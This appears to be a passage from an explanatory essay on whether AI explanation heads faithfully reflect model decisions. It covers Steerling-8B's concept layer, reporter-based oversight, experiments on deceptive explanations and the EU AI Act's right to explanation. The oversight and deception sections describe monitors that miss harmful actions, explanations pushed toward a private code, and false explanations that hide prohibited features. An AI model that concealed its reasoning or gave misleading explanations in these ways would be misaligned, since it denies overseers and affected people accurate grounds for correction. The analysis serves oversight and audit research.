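Prediction requires even less, only a regular association. The lender's original head names the wrong feature but still predicts most of the lender's decisions. Its predictions become less reliable when the applicants change, or when someone acts on the explanation. If an applicant raises her income because the head cited it, she breaks the association that the prediction relied on. The gains that observers made in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are useful for anticipating a language model's behaviour but too small to replace testing it.

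### Correcting a decision by editing its reason

Editing an explanation can correct a decision only if the model computes the decision from that explanation. If a radiologist changes "bone spurs: absent" to "present" on a parallel concept head, the arthritis grade stays the same. The radiologist can overrule the grade by hand, and the developer can keep the correction for later training. If neither happens, the record may be misleading, because it pairs a reason that a doctor approved with a grade that the network computed without it.

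Editing an explanation can change the decision only if the explanation is upstream of it, and a correct edit may still not improve the decision. In the leaky version of the loan model, even confirming a correct income reading could make the decision wrong. Anyone who offers users an editable explanation should first test how correct edits affect the model's decisions.

### A language model with a concept layer

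Madsen and colleagues, who work at the company Guide Labs, tried to build such a layer into a general language model, Steerling-8B. A language model normally turns its final internal state h into a score, or logit, for each token it might produce. Steerling-8B first splits that state into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

Here k̂ is a weighted sum of directions for known concepts, which come from a library of more than 33,000 named topics and styles. The second part, û, does the same for about three times as many unknown concepts, which the model forms during training without human labels. The remainder is ε = h − k̂ − û. Because the last step is linear, the logit for token y splits in the same way:

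ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the model's list of output weights for that token. The final model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at each position, so a user can list how much each one added to a token's score.

The three parts always add up to h because ε is whatever the concepts leave over, so the exact sum doesn't show that the concept detector works. Suppose the known concepts contribute 3 to a token's logit, the unknown ones 5 and the remainder 2, making 10. If the detector broke and the known concepts contributed 0, the remainder would become 5 and the total would still be 10. Editing k̂ changes the output only if the software keeps ε at its old value instead of recomputing it. To discourage the model from relying on the remainder, Madsen and colleagues randomly drop it out during training and train the unknown concepts to capture what the known ones miss.

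They then measure how much of each logit comes from concepts:

concept contribution = (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

In the example, 80% of the logit magnitude passes through the layer. The average was 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after training on instructions, so 11% to 12% bypasses the layer. The share a reader can understand is smaller than these averages suggest, because they count unknown concepts as explained. Removing the remainder would have raised the figure to 100% by construction, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because the model lost too much capability without it. The layer also comes after the main network, so it doesn't explain how the model arrived at its concepts from the text. Madsen and colleagues state that they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

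Their steering tests show why validity belongs on the list. They steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal state in the layers before the concept layer. After pretraining, roughly a third of concepts never activated at any steering strength, because training had not included such edits. Short training phases with deliberate edits helped. On a test with 72 random concepts, a judge model's score for the presence of the concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and its score for text quality rose from 0.97 to 1.06. Before those phases, naming the concept in the prompt had scored 0.91 for presence and 1.59 for quality. Steering therefore made the concept more present than prompting did, but the text was worse. Steering also doesn't establish that the concepts listed for an earlier answer caused that answer.

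The cost of all this is hard to pin down. The concept layer makes up about 4% of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without it over a thousandfold range of computing power, and concluded that it shifts the scaling trends by a small, fixed amount instead of imposing a growing penalty. But the concept library made up about 89% of the smallest models, which distorts the fitted trends, and the comparison with other 8-billion-parameter models doesn't isolate the layer:

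| | Steerling-8B | Average of comparable open models |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, seven benchmarks | 51.6% | 57.8% (six models) |
| After instruction training, six benchmarks | 33.6% | 45.4% (five models) |

The other base models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power as Steerling-8B, and their data and designs were different. Comparing Steerling-8B with a version trained identically but without the concept layer would show the layer's effect.

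### Overseeing a capable system

An overseer wants to know when a system misbehaves, including when the misbehavior improves its results. One advantage of a parallel reporter here is that developers can reward its honesty separately from the system's success. An upstream explanation is usually also rewarded for the system's success, which can push it towards a private code.

The reporter still has to recognise misconduct that its training didn't cover, and models trained to disclose one kind of influence have been poor at disclosing others. Suppose a system takes a million actions a day, one in a thousand is harmful, and the reporter flags 80% of the harmful ones. The other 200 harmful actions each day get a clean report. If they all involve the same kind of harm, the overseer may never learn that it is happening. Overseers therefore have good reason to stop and check an action when the reporter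 flags it, but little reason to let a dangerous action go ahead because its report is clean.

Controlling the system through its explanation would require a design in which the decision depends on the explanation and nothing that bypasses the explanation has enough influence to matter. Writing readable reasoning before an action isn't enough to ensure this. Alpamayo-1.5's stated direction matched its path only about half the time.

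### Why developers still choose parallel branches

The strongest reason to use a parallel head is accuracy, as the bird photos showed, because the decision doesn't have to pass through a list of concepts that may be incomplete.

Parallel heads are also easy to add. Yoshikawa and colleagues enabled ten finished image classifiers to produce maps by adding a set of weight differences. Madsen and colleagues, in contrast, had to label more than a trillion tokens with concepts and pretrain a new model on 320 processors for about three weeks. When developers freeze the trunk or block the explanation's gradient, adding a parallel head doesn't change the decisions. So a hospital that has already tested a classifier could add reasons beside its results without retesting the results.

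That same separation is the main argument against parallel heads. In a strict bottleneck, a wrong concept often leads to a wrong label, so ordinary accuracy tests may expose it. A parallel head can be wrong about the model in every case without lowering the model's accuracy, so those tests would not alert the developer.

The remaining safeguard is the reader, who might notice that a reason doesn't fit.

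### Whether people notice

Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, tested how well people spot false decisions that come with supporting explanations. They used a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and a method that highlights the words behind a classification. In the truthful condition, participants saw the network's own classification, with the words that supported it highlighted. In the deceptive condition, they saw the opposite classification, with the words that would support it highlighted.

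The researchers recruited 200 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person saw 25 reviews, drawn at random from both conditions, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the classification was correct. Excluding people who spent under five seconds per question or always gave the same answer left 3,500 answers from 140 people. Average agreement was 3.74 for truthful classifications and 3.58 for false ones. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008) but tiny, even though participants could read the review and judge it themselves.

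No participants saw a false classification without an explanation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the highlighted words from careless reading. The task also differed slightly from the parallel case, because participants had to notice a wrong decision accompanied by a fitting reason, whereas a parallel head may attach a false reason to a correct decision. A false reason should be harder to notice, because readers can check a review's label against its text, but applicants can't tell from a loan file which feature the model used.

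Schneider and colleagues review earlier experiments that are closer to the parallel case. Lakkaraju and Bastani found that explanations that hid a system's use of prohibited features, such as race and gender, could persuade people to trust it. Another study found that poor explanations lowered people's estimates of a model's accuracy, regardless of its actual accuracy. People apparently treat the quality of an explanation as a sign of the quality of the model, but with a parallel head the two can vary independently.

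Schneider and colleagues prove that an explanation's omission of a feature can be detected if two inputs differ only in that feature and receive different decisions. Software could use such a pair, for example two high-income applicants with different postcodes, to detect that the lender's explanation head omits postcode. An applicant who sees only her own file can't make the comparison.

Schneider and colleagues also trained detectors on examples of honest and altered explanations. Accuracy exceeded 90% for strong alterations but rarely passed 60% for very slight ones, where guessing gives 50%. A second method, which needs no labelled examples, trains 35 networks to imitate the reported decisions and checks whether the supplied explanations look unlike those of the imitators. It also worked only when the explanations were distorted enough. If a system always calls cats dogs and dogs cats,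 and gives matching explanations, someone who doesn't know what a cat is can't detect the deception. Schneider and colleagues recommend that the law give auditors access to the model itself, which would make most of this guesswork unnecessary.

### Contesting a decision

To contest a decision, a person needs to know which factors would change it. Suppose a lender's records show that an applicant has a low income and an unfavoured postcode. The lender refuses her and gives the reason "income is low". She proves that her income is high and the lender reruns the model, but her score rises from 0 to just 0.2, so the lender refuses her again. If the explanation had named her postcode, she could have checked that the lender had recorded it correctly, or argued that postcode is an unfair basis for lending.

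An accurate parallel explanation would serve an applicant as well as an upstream one, because she wants to change the facts or the rule, not the text of the explanation. But it has to be accurate in her case. A head that names the right factor for 95% of applicants doesn't help the other 5%.

The European Union's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation of a decision made using AI. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements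 of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and EU or national law can restrict it.

This wording doesn't mention causes or require the decision to depend on the explanation, so an accurate parallel explanation could qualify without being shown to be faithful. A false one, such as one that cites income when the decision rests on postcode, probably could not, because it doesn't give a main element of the decision. The duty also covers the organisation's decision, not just the model's output. If a loan officer reads the score and then decides, the lender has to explain what part the score played, and an explanation head's output doesn't cover that.

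The purpose of the right supports the stricter reading. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues that explanations must let people challenge decisions effectively. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights. People can't effectively challenge a decision if the reason they are given is false. But neither document is a court ruling, and Article 86 doesn't specify how accurate an explanation must be. The US rule for lenders is clearer because it requires the stated reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision.

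EU data protection law may also help. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, discusses an Advocate General's opinion that the existing right to information about automated decisions covers both the method of calculation and the reasons for a particular result.

It isn't entirely clear when Article 86 takes effect. The pre-amendment text of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page gives a start date of 2 August 2026. The amendment, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), doesn't list Article 86 among the provisions it postpones. But it moves the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk to 2 December 2027, and without that classification the right has little to apply to.

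The amended transitional rules also point to the later date. For most high-risk systems already on the market before then, the Act will apply only if their design changes significantly on or after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that keeps its current model unchanged might therefore never owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86.
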